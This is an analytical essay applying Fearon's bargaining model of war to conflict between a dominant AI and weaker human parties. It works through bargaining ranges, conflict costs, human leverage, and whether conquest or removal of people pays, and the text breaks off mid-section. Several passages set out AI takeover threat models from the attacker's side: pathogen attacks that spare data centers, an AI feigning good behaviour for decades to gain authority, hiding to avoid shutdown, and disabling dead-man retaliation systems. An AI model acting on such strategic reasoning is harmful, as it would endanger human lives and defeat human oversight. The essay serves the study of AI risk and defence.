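# Costly conflict and bargaining between a dominant AI and weaker parties

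## Why costly fighting leaves room for a settlement

The bargaining model of war, a theory in international relations and economics, treats war as a failed negotiation. Two sides want the same thing, such as a province or control of a government, and either can try to take it by force. Fighting kills people and wrecks property, so both sides would usually do better to agree on some division in advance. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why they did not agree. The standard statement of the theory is James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon, a political scientist, wrote about states, but his reasoning applies to any two parties that could fight or negotiate.

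Writers on AI have since applied the bargaining model to conflict between humans and AI systems with different goals. The hardest case is a dominant AI, meaning an AI, or a group of AIs acting together, that would very probably win a fight against everyone else. The model gives a reason to doubt that such an AI would simply take what it wanted, since even a near-certain winner loses something by fighting. But a deal can still leave the weaker side very little.

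### Two sides dividing a prize

Let A be the stronger side and B the weaker side, and let everything in dispute be worth 1 in total. A settlement gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. A wants x to be as high as possible, and B wants it to be as low as possible.

If the two sides don't settle, they fight, and Fearon treats the fight as a lottery. A's power, p, is the probability that A wins. The winner takes the whole prize, but each side bears a conflict cost, c_A or c_B, whether it wins or loses. These costs are measured as shares of the prize, so c_A = 0.05 means that fighting hurts A as much as losing a twentieth of the prize would.

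Fearon points out that, measured this way, costs are large when two states have little to gain by beating each other, even if neither expects much damage. Conversely, the same amount of destruction is a smaller share of a more valuable prize, which matters a good deal for AI.

Suppose for now that both sides are risk-neutral, which means that they value a gamble at its average payoff. A wins the whole prize with probability p, wins nothing otherwise, and pays c_A either way:

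A's value for fighting = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A = p − c_A

B wins with the remaining probability and pays its own cost:

B's value for fighting = (1 − p) − c_B

These two numbers are the sides' reservation values. A reservation value is the least that a side will accept in a deal, because it expects to get that much by fighting. So A accepts any share x above p − c_A. B accepts any deal in which its own share, 1 − x, is above 1 − p − c_B, and rearranging that condition gives x < p + c_B. Both sides prefer the deal to the fight when

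p − c_A < x < p + c_B

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, which does not depend on p, so A's power affects where the range lies but not how wide it is. Some settlement is therefore better for both sides than fighting, however lopsided the fight would be, as long as fighting costs them something.

If p + c_B is more than 1, B would rather hand over everything than fight, and the range stops at 1 because a share cannot be larger. Fearon's proof covers this case, and there is still a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting.

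A settlement leaves the two sides with a total of 1, while a fight leaves them with 1 − c_A − c_B on average. By settling, they can share the difference so that both are better off. In Fearon's example, two people can agree on how to split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better under any whole-dollar split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

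An example with a dominant AI needs more lopsided numbers. Suppose A, the AI, has a 0.9 chance of winning, and fighting lowers A's payoff by 0.05 and B's by 0.08.

| | A, the stronger side | B, the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| Average winnings from a fight | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Conflict cost | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Reservation value | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Most it can get in a deal the other side accepts | 0.98 | 0.15 |

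Both sides do better by settling than by fighting if A's share of the prize is between 0.85 and 0.98. B gets at most 0.15 of the prize in these settlements, and as little as 0.02.

This range does not depend on the status quo, which is the division in force until something changes it. Suppose that A currently holds 0.3. Fighting is worth 0.85 to A, so A would much rather fight than leave things as they are. Fearon points out that A has a third option, which is to negotiate a settlement. B would give up a great deal to avoid a fight, so A can get more than 0.85 without one. Many scholars before Fearon would have considered A's expected gain from attacking enough to explain the war. If the status quo already lies between 0.85 and 0.98, neither side can gain by attacking.

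How the costs divide between the two sides depends on how they are modeled. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025), fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize and the winner takes what survives. If d is 0.13, the total loss is the same as in the table. A's reservation value is then 0.9 × 0.87, or about 0.78, and B's is 0.1 × 0.87, or about 0.09. The bargaining range is as wide as before, but B's share now runs from about 0.09 to about 0.22. B does better because A, as the likely winner, bears most of the damage to the prize. A weaker party is therefore in a better bargaining position when war would ruin what the stronger party wants than when war would mainly hurt the weaker party itself.

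### What the result assumes

Fearon considers his assumptions mild, and for states he may well be right. But each of them can fail, and the example shows how badly they must fail before there is no room for a settlement.

The two sides need to agree roughly on p. If B is too optimistic and puts A's chance of winning at 0.75 instead of 0.9, B values fighting at 0.25 − 0.08 = 0.17, while A will concede no more than 0.15. No deal is then acceptable to both, even though fighting is as wasteful as before. In general, a deal exists as long as their estimates of A's chances differ by no more than c_A + c_B, here 0.13. Fearon defends the assumption that they agree by arguing that there is only one true probability, and that rational leaders with the same information should arrive at the same estimate of it.

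The prize also has to be divisible. If the only possible outcomes were that A gets everything or B gets everything, the example would end in war, since B would rather fight for its 0.02 than accept nothing. Fearon doubts that many disputes are like this. States can add money or other concessions to a deal, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. A prize that can't be split can also be awarded by lottery. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts among their families. In the example, a lottery that gave A a 90% chance of the whole prize would be worth 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B. Both would prefer this to fighting, because the lottery has the same odds as the war without the damage.

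The argument also requires that neither side enjoys fighting for its own sake, or the "cost" of war would be a benefit. Fearon further assumes that neither side is a gambler, meaning one that prefers an even chance of everything to a certain half. Caution on both sides widens the range of possible deals, and some deals would exist even if fighting were free. A taste for gambles narrows the range. If A values any share at its square, half the prize is worth only a quarter of the whole to it, and A holds out for about 0.92 instead of 0.85. If B has the same taste, it will accept no share for A above about 0.86, so no deal is left. Fearon thinks that few leaders have been gamblers of this kind, with Hitler as a possible exception. We have much less evidence about AIs. An AI that placed very little value on any outcome short of near-total control would be a gambler by this definition.

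Fearon also treats each side as a single decision-maker who bears the costs of the war. He acknowledges that leaders often start wars whose costs fall on other people, but sets this aside to study the simpler case. That simplification is harder to justify when one side is humanity, which has no single government and could fail to accept an offer that nearly everyone would take.

Wars still happen, and Fearon gives three reasons why bargaining can break down. First, one side may have private information about its strength or resolve and a motive to bluff, so the other side rejects a deal it should have accepted. Second, there may be a commitment problem, in which one side cannot bind itself to keep a deal that both prefer to war. Third, there may be only a few ways to divide the prize, none of them within the bargaining range, though Fearon finds this less convincing than the other two.

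### Barnett's argument for compromise

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has made this argument, largely in forum comments, to people who expect a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human goals, to seize control of the world. He summarized it briefly in a July 2024 comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks when an AI would choose to seek power. One of Carlsmith's premises is that some AIs will be able to take over the world very easily, by many different methods and with a very high chance of success.

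Barnett does not dispute that premise. In the discussion under *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he replies that "A takeover can be both possible and easy without being rational." He has in mind an AI that weighs benefits against costs. It can try to take control of everything by force, or it can trade, compromise and get rich within a system of law, then spend its wealth on whatever it wants. Force uses up resources that the AI could have put to better use, and it carries some risk of defeat. The AI therefore has to work out how much more a takeover would bring than the peaceful course, after the costs. The ease of a takeover is only part of this calculation. Human weakness makes humans easier to beat, but it also means they pose little threat to the AI, which lowers the benefit of beating them.

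"Easy" could mean either that the AI is more likely to win or that winning costs it less. If p in the example rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and the costs stay the same, A's reservation value rises to 0.94, and the range now runs from 0.94 to 1. The deal is worse for B, but A still has no reason to fight, because better odds also improve the terms it can get by negotiating. Barnett is right in this sense. If winning instead becomes less costly, c_A falls and the range narrows. The range exists as long as any cost remains, but the AI's reason to prefer a deal weakens as c_A falls.

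Barnett is also right that misaligned values cannot by themselves explain a war. Many people who accept that rich and powerful humans would trade with the weak think that an AI with alien values would behave differently. Barnett answers that he does not fully share the values of almost anybody else on Earth, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered him. This example is weak evidence, because laws and police protect him and the rest of the world is not a single agent deciding what to do about his property. A better argument comes from the model, in which A and B want exactly opposite things from the division, and so have something to bargain over, but still prefer a settlement.

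One reply in the same discussion was that Barnett had introduced the word "violent" himself, while Carlsmith was writing about takeover in a broader sense. This is a good objection, because Barnett's summary concerns an AI that acquires power unlawfully or destructively, and his argument relies on the costs of doing so. An AI that gained control through persuasion, or by slowly buying up important assets, might avoid those costs. Fearon's model doesn't cover that case, because B in the model can always choose to fight.

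A larger difficulty is that Fearon's result does not establish the kind of compromise Barnett has in mind, a continuing system of law in which humans would probably keep many of their rights and much of their wealth. Humans today control practically everything, and AI systems own nothing. If an AI could already win with probability 0.9 at the costs in the example, that status quo would lie far outside the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, and peace would require humans to hand over at least 85 per cent of what they have. A deal that left them 2 per cent or slightly more would fall within the range, and so would count as a compromise in the model. The bargaining argument is therefore a reason to expect a settlement instead of a war, but a much weaker reason to expect one that people would like.

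Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from similar premises but are less hopeful. They use game theory to argue that under present law humans and AIs would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. The waste of fighting doesn't prevent an attack in that situation, because neither side can count on the other to hold back. This is compatible with Fearon's result, since a range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting can exist but be of no use if they have no way to hold each other to one.

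Goldstein also applies Fearon's model only to AIs with roughly human-level power. He thinks it has no use for systems dramatically stronger than humans, because the costs of conflict shrink as the gap in power grows, and he compares the case to people stepping on ant-hills. A bargaining range exists at any level of power so long as fighting costs something, but it can be too narrow to matter, and Barnett's argument needs one wide enough to give the AI a real motive to settle.

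So it is easy to show that a bargaining range exists between a dominant AI and weaker parties. Much more depends on how wide the range remains once the AI can win with few losses, where in that range the deal would fall, and whether the AI would still honour the terms as it grew stronger.

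## How the range changes as fighting becomes cheap for the stronger side

### The most the weaker side can get

A accepts nothing below its reservation value, p − c_A. Everything in dispute adds up to 1, so B can never get more than the remainder:

B's ceiling = 1 − (p − c_A) = 1 − p + c_A

The most B can get from a bargain is 1 − p + c_A, where 1 − p is B's chance of winning a fight and c_A is the cost B can impose on A by fighting. Good negotiators can bring B closer to this ceiling but not above it. The ceiling drops as A becomes more likely to win and loses less by fighting.

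| A's chance of winning (p) | A's conflict cost (c_A) | B's chance of winning (1 − p) | B's ceiling (1 − p + c_A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of economic models of conflict, points out that if both sides agree on the odds of winning, they would rather divide the prize in proportion to military strength than fight. In the last row of the table, that division gives B a thousandth of the prize, and the best deal B could get is only twice as much.

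If p alone rose from 0.9 to 0.99 and c_A stayed at 0.05, the ceiling would fall from 0.15 to 0.06. It could not fall below 0.05 even if A were certain to win. So once p is close to 1, the most B can get depends almost entirely on c_A. Barnett's point that an easy takeover can still be irrational holds at any p, but it should comfort humans only if a near-certain winner would still lose a lot by fighting.

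*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) reaches the same limit by modeling only a division of resources and a loss to each side if bargaining fails, with no battle. An AI that needs nothing from humans and does not care about them will concede a share no larger than the fraction of its output that they could make it lose. This is the ceiling above with p set to 1. Humans end up better off than before AI only if the share they need for that is smaller than this fraction. If AI made resources 20 times as productive in human hands, then under the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, people would need a twentieth of all resources to live as well as before, and could get it only if they could make the AI lose more than a twentieth of its output. Mohseni assumes, but does not derive, that the fraction humans could make the AI lose shrinks as AI grows more capable,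 because the same damage is a smaller part of a larger output.

Heavier losses for B do not raise the ceiling. Suppose B's conflict cost in the first row of the table rises from 0.08 to 0.5. The two sides' combined cost rises from 0.13 to 0.55, so they could share a larger saving by avoiding war. But B's best possible share is still 0.15, while the least it would accept drops from 0.02 to 0. The range widens only below B's old minimum. Human extinction is a very large c_B, and it could go with a very small c_A. A war between humans and AI may be so terrible that a deal must be possible, as people sometimes argue, but the size of the human losses does not raise the most that humans could get.

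The US government's treaties with American Indian nations are an example of a stronger side using its strength to get better terms without always having to fight. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, tested a theory of force in negotiation on these treaties and concluded that the government used its military superiority to push down the price it paid for Indian land.

### What fighting would cost a dominant AI

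So far c_A has been a single number, but it covers several different losses, and they need not all shrink at the same rate.

The most obvious loss from fighting is the machines, energy and effort that an AI would use to overcome human resistance. A more capable AI would probably need fewer resources to win, and it would also have more of them. A war that used up the equivalent of ten large data centers would consume a tenth of the prize if there were a hundred to fight over, and a thousandth if there were ten thousand.

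Damage to the prize depends on the choice of weapon. *Extinction Attacks*, a Substack essay, considers that choice from the attacker's side. Nuclear strikes on every city would cripple humanity but also destroy most of the data centers that the AI runs on, while an engineered pathogen would leave the hardware intact. An AI with more weapons to choose from can pick ones that spare what it wants, so this damage should fall too. A smaller attack could be enough, because the AI only has to leave humanity too weak to recover its position, not kill everyone.

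The loss from delay is harder to judge. Chips wear out, and according to *Extinction Attacks* an AI that killed the people who make and power them would have only a few years to replace the whole supply chain, from mines to electrical grids. Without enough robots to do this, it would be destroying its own means of survival. With enough robots, its remaining loss would be time. Losing a year might take away about a thousandth of what an AI with thousand-year plans hopes to achieve, but it could take away most of it for an AI that expects a rival or a successor soon. Greater capability doesn't obviously make this loss smaller.

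Retaliation means harm that the survivors, or other AIs, inflict after the attack begins. A dominant AI would very probably beat all of them, so it has less to fear than an ordinary aggressor, but winning could still damage it.

Because p already includes the chance that A loses the prize, c_A should include only what a defeated AI loses beyond the prize. That loss could be large. A pathogen meant to kill billions might kill 100 million, and if people traced it to the AI, they would probably shut the system down and search every server for its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If this extra loss is worth 0.2 of the prize, it adds 0.02 to c_A when the AI has a 0.1 chance of failing, and 0.002 when the chance is 0.01. An AI could try to improve its odds by preparing for longer, but that gives humans more time to notice. This trade-off is a serious restraint on a strong AI,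 but less so if the AI is also good at hiding.

An attacker also chooses when to attack. The essay describes an AI that behaves well for decades while people give it more and more authority, so that its odds improve and the cost of an attack falls. The c_A that matters for bargaining is therefore the cost of the least costly way to win, including the cost of waiting. Estimates of c_A that assume a sudden attack tomorrow will tend to be too high.

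### When no settlement exists

Fearon's proof assumes that fighting is costly for both sides. A dominant AI's cost of fighting, c_A, could be negative, because winning might bring a benefit that outweighs the losses. The usual example is that humans who have built one powerful AI could build a rival with different goals, and removing the people able to do so would remove that threat.

Suppose that fighting costs A 0.01 and that ending this danger is worth 0.03 to it, so c_A is −0.02. With p at 0.99, A's reservation value is 1.01, which is more than the whole prize, and B's ceiling is −0.01. A would rather fight than accept B's surrender of everything in dispute. In general, the bargaining range is empty when 1 − p + c_A is below zero, meaning that A's net benefit from fighting is larger than B's chance of winning. That benefit has to exceed 0.1 when p is 0.9, but only 0.001 when p is 0.999.

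The war could still be enormously wasteful, since B might lose far more than A gains. Ordinarily B would offer A part of what it would save by avoiding war in return for peace, but here B has already offered all it has.

However, a deal could cover the danger as well as the territory if humans agreed not to build another powerful AI and accepted inspections. If the inspections were free and reliable, A would get the benefit without a war, and c_A would go back to 0.01. Whether the range is empty therefore depends on what peace costs A. The political scientist Andrew Coe argues that scholars of war have neglected the costs of peace. In his 2012 dissertation, *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, he argues that war sometimes happens because peace would leave both sides worse off. Peace can require each side to keep arming, or one side to enforce its wishes with sanctions and rewards or to extract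 tribute. He uses the cost of arming to explain the Iraq War.

For a dominant AI, the cost of peace would include monitoring what humans build. If monitoring costs A a share m of everything in dispute, B's ceiling becomes 1 − p + c_A − m. With p = 0.99, c_A = 0.01 and m = 0.03, the ceiling is again −0.01. Concessions could make the problem worse. Baliga and Sjöström describe "Ethelred's trap", named after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave him alone, in which payments only make the other side a bigger threat. An AI might reason that any wealth it left to humans could fund a competitor. But Baliga and Sjöström also note that a series of short-term deals can avoid war if power grows smoothly with wealth and the side receiving the payments can keep short-term promises. An AI that left humans a little at a time, and checked what they did with it, would be using this method.

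Native American history offers some evidence that violence increases when fighting gets cheaper relative to negotiating. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney 1994) models the choice between fighting and negotiating in land disputes between white settlers and Native Americans. As The American Conservative summarizes it, disputes were more likely to turn violent when one side's fighting costs fell, perhaps because it had better weapons, and more likely to end in a bargain when negotiating was cheap, perhaps because neighboring tribes recognized a tribe's claim. The journalist John Tierney, quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, says that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, when settlers usually had to fight for land themselves or rely on local militias. Over the next three decades, after the creation of a standing army, battles outnumbered treaties.

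This fits the idea that a side fights more when fighting costs it less, but the evidence is imperfect. The United States was also growing stronger in other ways during the same years. The army shifted the costs of fighting from settlers to the federal government, which is different from lowering them. Lower fighting costs alone should only have produced worse treaties for the weaker side, as Wood's finding about land prices suggests. For them to produce more battles, something else must have hindered a deal, such as the cost of negotiating or enforcing one.

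*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game where humans choose between trusting an AI and striking first, and the AI chooses between cooperating and fighting. If the AI's net incentive to confront humans is zero or more, conflict is the only equilibrium. Neither player can offer the other a share of anything, so the game ends in conflict even where Fearon would find a settlement, such as when an AI would gain by attacking but would gain more from a large concession. The result applies to bargaining only when the bargaining range is empty.

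Barnett would say that the benefit of removing humans shrinks along with the AI's losses from fighting. That is fair, because an AI so far ahead that no human project could catch up has little to fear from a rival that humans might build. But both the benefit and the losses are then close to zero, and bargaining theory doesn't determine which is larger. An AI that would gain a ten-thousandth of the prize by removing humans, and lose a hundred-thousandth of it in the fighting, would have a reason to attack if its chance of failure were small enough.

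Goldstein doesn't try to settle the matter for AIs of this kind, so he limits his theory to a wide middle range of power. Mohseni notes that Salib and Goldstein's joint work also leaves out the most capable systems, because these might have no use for humans and face no danger in attacking them. Goldstein's comparison with people who step on ant-hills also shows something that the formula for B's ceiling leaves out. These people never consider an offer from the ants, because stopping to think about them would take more effort than stepping on them. Even a very small m is therefore enough to empty the range.

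This doesn't necessarily mean that the stronger side will start a fight. Most ant-hills survive because nobody wants the ground they stand on. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a reason to think humans would fare worse. It compares AI systems to invasive species because developers build AI to do what humans now do, and it notes that human activity is unintentionally causing a mass extinction of other species.

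### Raising the stronger side's costs

If B cannot improve its odds of winning, it can still try to raise c_A. When A is nearly certain to win, B can claim only about as much as it can make A lose, so to claim 5 per cent of everything, B must credibly threaten to make A lose 5 per cent of everything.

B's most direct threat is scorched earth, destroying the prize before A can take it. If B can ruin a fraction d of the prize, A's expected loss is p × d, because the destruction matters to A only if A wins. With p = 0.999 and d = 0.05, B's ceiling rises from about 0.001 to 0.051. The threat would raise the ceiling even if B had no chance of winning.

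B's threat works only if B can destroy things that A wants. Burning crops would matter little to an AI that wanted minerals and sunlight, and d falls as more of the AI's wealth moves out of human reach. B also lives on what it threatens to burn. If A is about to kill everyone, people have nothing to lose by carrying out the threat. But if A demands only 90 per cent of what they have, carrying it out would destroy the 10 per cent that A had offered to leave them, and A may reasonably doubt that they would do it. Goldstein adds that armies often spare farms and homes because they want their own spared, while an AI may have no such territory to protect. Its data centers may also stand inside human cities, so attacking them could kill a great many people and raise c_B along with c_A.

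In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), humans facing a stronger, acquisitive AI make theft unprofitable by threatening to produce only what they need to live on. This protects them only as long as the AI wants what they produce.

Guerrilla resistance makes it more costly for A to hold what it has won. Slantchev, a political scientist who models war as a costly form of bargaining, finds that states can end up fighting even with complete information, and his result depends on their ability to hurt their opponents and to bear being hurt in return. Guerrillas rely on both, especially on being willing to suffer for longer than the occupier. An AI that lost only replaceable machines would be hard to outlast. Guerrillas also depend on distance and cover. Human armies weaken the further they are from home, and Goldstein sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Fighters who hide among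 civilians are safer when the occupier wants those civilians alive or fears for its own civilians. An AI might have no civilians of its own for anyone to threaten, and if it also had no use for human workers, it could treat everyone as a target.

Automatic retaliation can make a threat of revenge credible. People could put explosive charges under data centers and set them to go off unless somebody sent a regular signal. Nobody would then have to choose revenge after a defeat, so the AI could not count on them losing their nerve. When the AI was nearly certain to win, a system with an even chance of destroying a tenth of the prize would add about 0.05 to c_A. The system would add only about 0.001 if the AI could disable it 99 times out of 100. This is a serious weakness, since the system would depend on sensors, software and communications, where a dominant AI would probably be strongest.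 The choice of weapons is also limited. Goldstein observes that biological weapons may do nothing to AI systems, and that nuclear weapons may be no more of a threat than other weapons to a system that exists mainly on the cloud. Accidents are another danger. Baliga and Sjöström point out that a faulty warning system can make a country fire its missiles in the mistaken belief that a war has begun, and an automatic system leaves nobody to catch the mistake.

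*Extinction Attacks* recommends less dramatic measures. Governments could keep data centers connected to national power grids, keep human workers in the chip supply chain, track chips so that no large cluster goes unmonitored, and adopt a policy of deleting any model that attempts a mass attack. These measures seem more promising than revenge because they make an attack harder to plan and to survive. But they depend on humans controlling the grid, the factories and the monitoring, so they would hinder an AI approaching dominance much more than one that had already taken over the institutions that run them. Companies would also have an incentive to undo some of these measures, for instance by automating chip production to save money.

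A weak side can also try harder. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, observed that poorer contenders often gain ground on richer ones, and attributed this to their stronger incentive to put resources into the struggle. Suppose, for example, that A has 99 units of resources and B has 1. Each divides its resources between production and fighting, and each takes a share of total output equal to its share of the total fighting effort. B does best by putting its whole unit into fighting, because its own production is worth little compared with a share of A's. A does best by putting 9 units into fighting. B then provides a tenth of the fighting effort and takes a tenth of the 90 units that A produces, so it ends with 9 units after starting with 1. A ends with 81, so it would accept any settlement giving it more than 81 of the original 100 units, and B could hold out for nearly 19.

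If something like this held between humans and a dominant AI, the ceiling would be much higher than the table suggests. But in the example, a unit of B's effort counts as much as a unit of A's. If each unit of A's effort counted a hundred times as much, A would spend slightly less than 1 unit, B would take about 1 per cent of output, and B's ceiling in a settlement would drop to about 3. Hirshleifer found that the richer side gains relative to the poorer when conflict is decisive enough, meaning that a lead in effort produces a much larger lead in results. In the example with equal units, if shares depended on the fourth power of effort, B would end up with less than 1 per cent of output. Both conditions could well hold in a contest with a dominant AI. In the example, B can also turn its resources into weapons before A can act, and an AI that foresaw this would have a reason to strike first.

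## Whether conquest pays when the conquered people's labour is worthless

So far the prize has been a fixed stock of land, machines and materials, worth the same to the stronger side whoever lives there. But people can add to the prize by growing food, making chips or running power stations, and a conqueror who kills them or drives them away loses that work. The value of their work therefore affects what a stronger side would want to do with them.

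### Trade, rule or remove

Suppose the stronger side has three choices. It can leave the weaker people alone and trade with them. It can rule them, taking the income from their land and making them work. Or it can remove them, by expulsion or killing, and take over the land.

In this invented example, the land is worth 4 a year. Ruling the conquered people costs 3 a year in upkeep and policing. Removing them costs 2 a year when the stronger side spreads the expense over the years it expects to hold the land.

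| | Forced labour is valuable | Forced labour is poor, but trade is good | Labour is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of forced labour | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Gain from trade | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Trade** | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Rule** (4 + forced labour − 3) | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| **Remove** (4 − 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Removal has the same payoff in every column because it makes no use of labour. It is the best policy in the last column only because the payoffs of the other two have fallen. With these costs, ruling beats removal whenever forced labour is worth more than 1, and trade beats removal whenever it brings in more than 2. Valuable labour therefore makes subjection more attractive, but it also protects people from removal.

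The costs matter as much as the labour. If removal cost 3.5 a year, the stronger side would do better to rule people whose work it couldn't use. If ruling and removal each cost more than 4, it would leave them alone. But removal will tend to cost a patient stronger side less per year, because it pays for removal once and for upkeep every year. A one-time expense of 20 comes to 2 a year over ten years and 0.2 a year over a hundred. Cheap surveillance favours ruling by lowering the cost of policing, but it doesn't reduce upkeep, because people need land and energy to live, and an AI could put both to other uses.

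The table also leaves out bargaining. In the last column, removal is worth 2 to the stronger side, so the weaker people could offer it land worth a little more than 2 and keep the rest, as Native nations often did in treaties with the United States. They could keep land worth almost 2, the cost of removing them, which is the ceiling from the last section for a side with no chance of winning. Useful work raises the ceiling. If trade with them were worth 1 a year, and forcing them to work brought in no more than that, they could keep land worth almost 3.

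### What conquerors have gained

The best-known evidence that ruling can pay comes from *Does Conquest Pay?* (Liberman 1996), which studies occupied industrial societies in the twentieth century, including those under German occupation in both world wars, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Liberman concludes that ruthless invaders can overcome strikes, sabotage and slow work by repressing opposition and compelling people to collaborate. Many scholars had believed that modern nationalism made conquest unprofitable by provoking such resistance. He leaves out the costs of winning the war and of retaliation by other countries, so his question is close to the one in the table, whether holding a conquered people pays.

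*How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* finds that France's payments to Germany between 1940 and 1944 were among the largest international transfers on record. Using a model of economic growth, it estimates that they required the French to cut consumption by 16 per cent for twenty years, before counting the burden of drafting workers to Germany. The French could pay this much only because they were still working. But gain was not the Nazi regime's only motive. The regime murdered millions of people whose labour it could have used, so the table can't predict what a conqueror will do if it wants something other than income.

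In *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Brooks doubts that Liberman's cases show what conquest usually yields, because they include only countries that an invader subdued well enough to exploit. A people that fights hard before it is beaten will probably resist hard afterwards, so Germany might have found an occupied Britain much less profitable than France.

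Brooks also disputes the only case from after the Second World War, the Soviet empire. A RAND study put the empire's cost as high as 3 per cent of Soviet national product in 1980, with 64 per cent of that spent in Eastern Europe. In 1988 a report shocked the Soviet premier by estimating that subsidies to the East European allies came to $17 billion a year. The Soviet leadership had kept control, but it had to support the people it controlled. This is a serious objection to any general claim that ruthless rule pays.

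Brooks argues that conquest now pays less in the richest countries because their wealth depends heavily on skilled people, and a conqueror has trouble getting the best work out of them. It can't easily tell whether an engineer staring out of the window is solving a problem or wasting time, and watching workers closely is likely to reduce innovation. Investors also won't risk money on new ideas where the ruler can seize the proceeds. In the table, such a country moves from the first column to the second, because forced labour loses value while free labour keeps it.

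Production has also spread across borders. A conqueror that seizes a car transmission factory may still have to buy or build the other parts of the car. Customers abroad can find another supplier, and people can move their money out before the army arrives. When Iraqi forces searched the computers of Kuwait City's banks in 1990, the money had already been transferred abroad electronically.

These arguments are less reassuring when the conqueror is a dominant AI. Spreading production across many countries protects them from a state that can take only one or two, but an AI that could beat everyone could take the whole supply chain. Surveillance would probably be easier for it too. Liberman argued that computers and photocopiers help rebels less than cameras, tiny microphones and data banks help the police, and AI has strengthened his argument. Most importantly, Brooks compares what people produce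 freely with what they produce under an occupier, so his argument doesn't apply to the people in the last column of the table, who have nothing to withhold.

Oil is a harder test, because a conqueror can extract it without much help from the local population. Coe and Markowitz (2021), in *Crude Calculations*, ask why powerful countries no longer conquer states whose wealth would be easy to extract. They explain it by the conqueror's own productivity, which affects the profits of conquest in opposing ways. Higher productivity raises the opportunity cost of conquest, meaning what the conqueror could have earned by using the same people and equipment elsewhere. If the stronger side's soldiers could produce twice as much at home, ruling in the example would cost 6 and removal 4. Even with worthless labour, the stronger side would then gain nothing by taking land worth 4.

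Productivity might restrain an AI in the same way at first, while it has few robots and plenty of other work for them. But if it could build robots easily and was running short of land and energy instead, the value of land would rise along with the cost of taking it. If both doubled, the AI would gain 4 a year from removal instead of 2. So the restraint that Coe and Markowitz describe is strong while the AI's machines are the bottleneck but becomes weak once land is.

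The economist Evsey Domar observed in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) that where good land is free, peasants can leave and farm for themselves, so a landowner has to pay them nearly everything they produce. Landowners who want to live off peasants then need a government that ties the peasants down. Domar had in mind Russia, where serfdom tightened in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries as land became plentiful relative to people. Scarce labour doesn't always lead to bondage, though. Labour also became scarce in Western Europe after the Black Death, and serfdom there declined. Scarcity makes labour valuable and gives the strong a motive to coerce workers, but they also need enough power and unity to do it.

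The historian Patrick Wolfe argues in *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006) that settlers in places such as the United States and Australia mainly wanted land rather than labour, so the people living there were in the way. He contrasts how white Americans classified Black and Native people. The rules counted almost anyone with African ancestry as Black, but tended to stop counting people as Native once they had enough other ancestry. Wolfe connects this to the fact that enslaved people's children added to an owner's wealth, while Native children added to the number of people with a claim on the land. His term "elimination" covers killing, but also expulsion, breaking up tribal land into private plots, and taking children away to assimilate them.

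The contrast doesn't hold in every case, because settlers sometimes needed Native workers, as on the cattle stations of northern Australia, but that exception is consistent with the table. Wolfe's account is the best historical evidence for the table's last column, and it also suggests that removal can take forms other than massacre. An AI that wanted land and energy could push people out without declaring war, by buying up what they need or by making them dependent on the AI.

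### Mohseni's model of an AI that needs people less and less

In land disputes between humans, labour keeps some value. AI could reduce that value to zero, and Mohseni models what happens as it falls. The last section used only the endpoint of this model, where the AI needs nothing from humans.

In the model, humans get a share x of one unit of resources and the AI gets the rest, 1 − x. Each unit of resources yields the AI an output of κ, its capability, as long as humans get at least x̄, the share that keeps their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If they get less, the AI produces only a fraction θ of that output. So θ measures the AI's independence from humans, ranging from 0, where it can produce nothing without them, to 1, where it loses no output without them.

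Consider an AI that doesn't care about humans at all. It compares two outputs:

With a deal that gives humans x: κ × (1 − x)

Alone, with all the resources: κ × θ

The deal is better for the AI only if x, the fraction of its output it gives humans, is less than 1 − θ, the fraction that depends on them. Capability, κ, multiplies the AI's payoff both with and without the deal, so it cancels out. A more capable AI is therefore no less willing to deal with humans unless it also needs them less.

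Mohseni also calculates the minimum share of resources, x_h, that humans need to be at least as well off as before AI existed. He models human welfare as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the human share of resources and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything (x = 1) and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. With AI, they reach the same welfare when sx = 1, so x_h = 1/s. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, humans need a tenth of them.

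Trade can therefore leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if some share is above x_h, no smaller than x̄, and below 1 − θ. Such a share exists only when

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

With x_h = 0.1 and, say, x̄ = 0.05, the limit is θ = 0.9. Below this limit, the AI depends on humans for more than a tenth of its output and could spare the tenth they need.

Humans also have some leverage if they can hurt the AI when bargaining fails. Mohseni writes this as γ, the output they could make the AI lose, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources at full productivity. The AI's alternative to a deal falls to κ × (θ − γ), so it will concede any share below 1 − θ + γ. Here is how the numbers come out when humans need 0.1:

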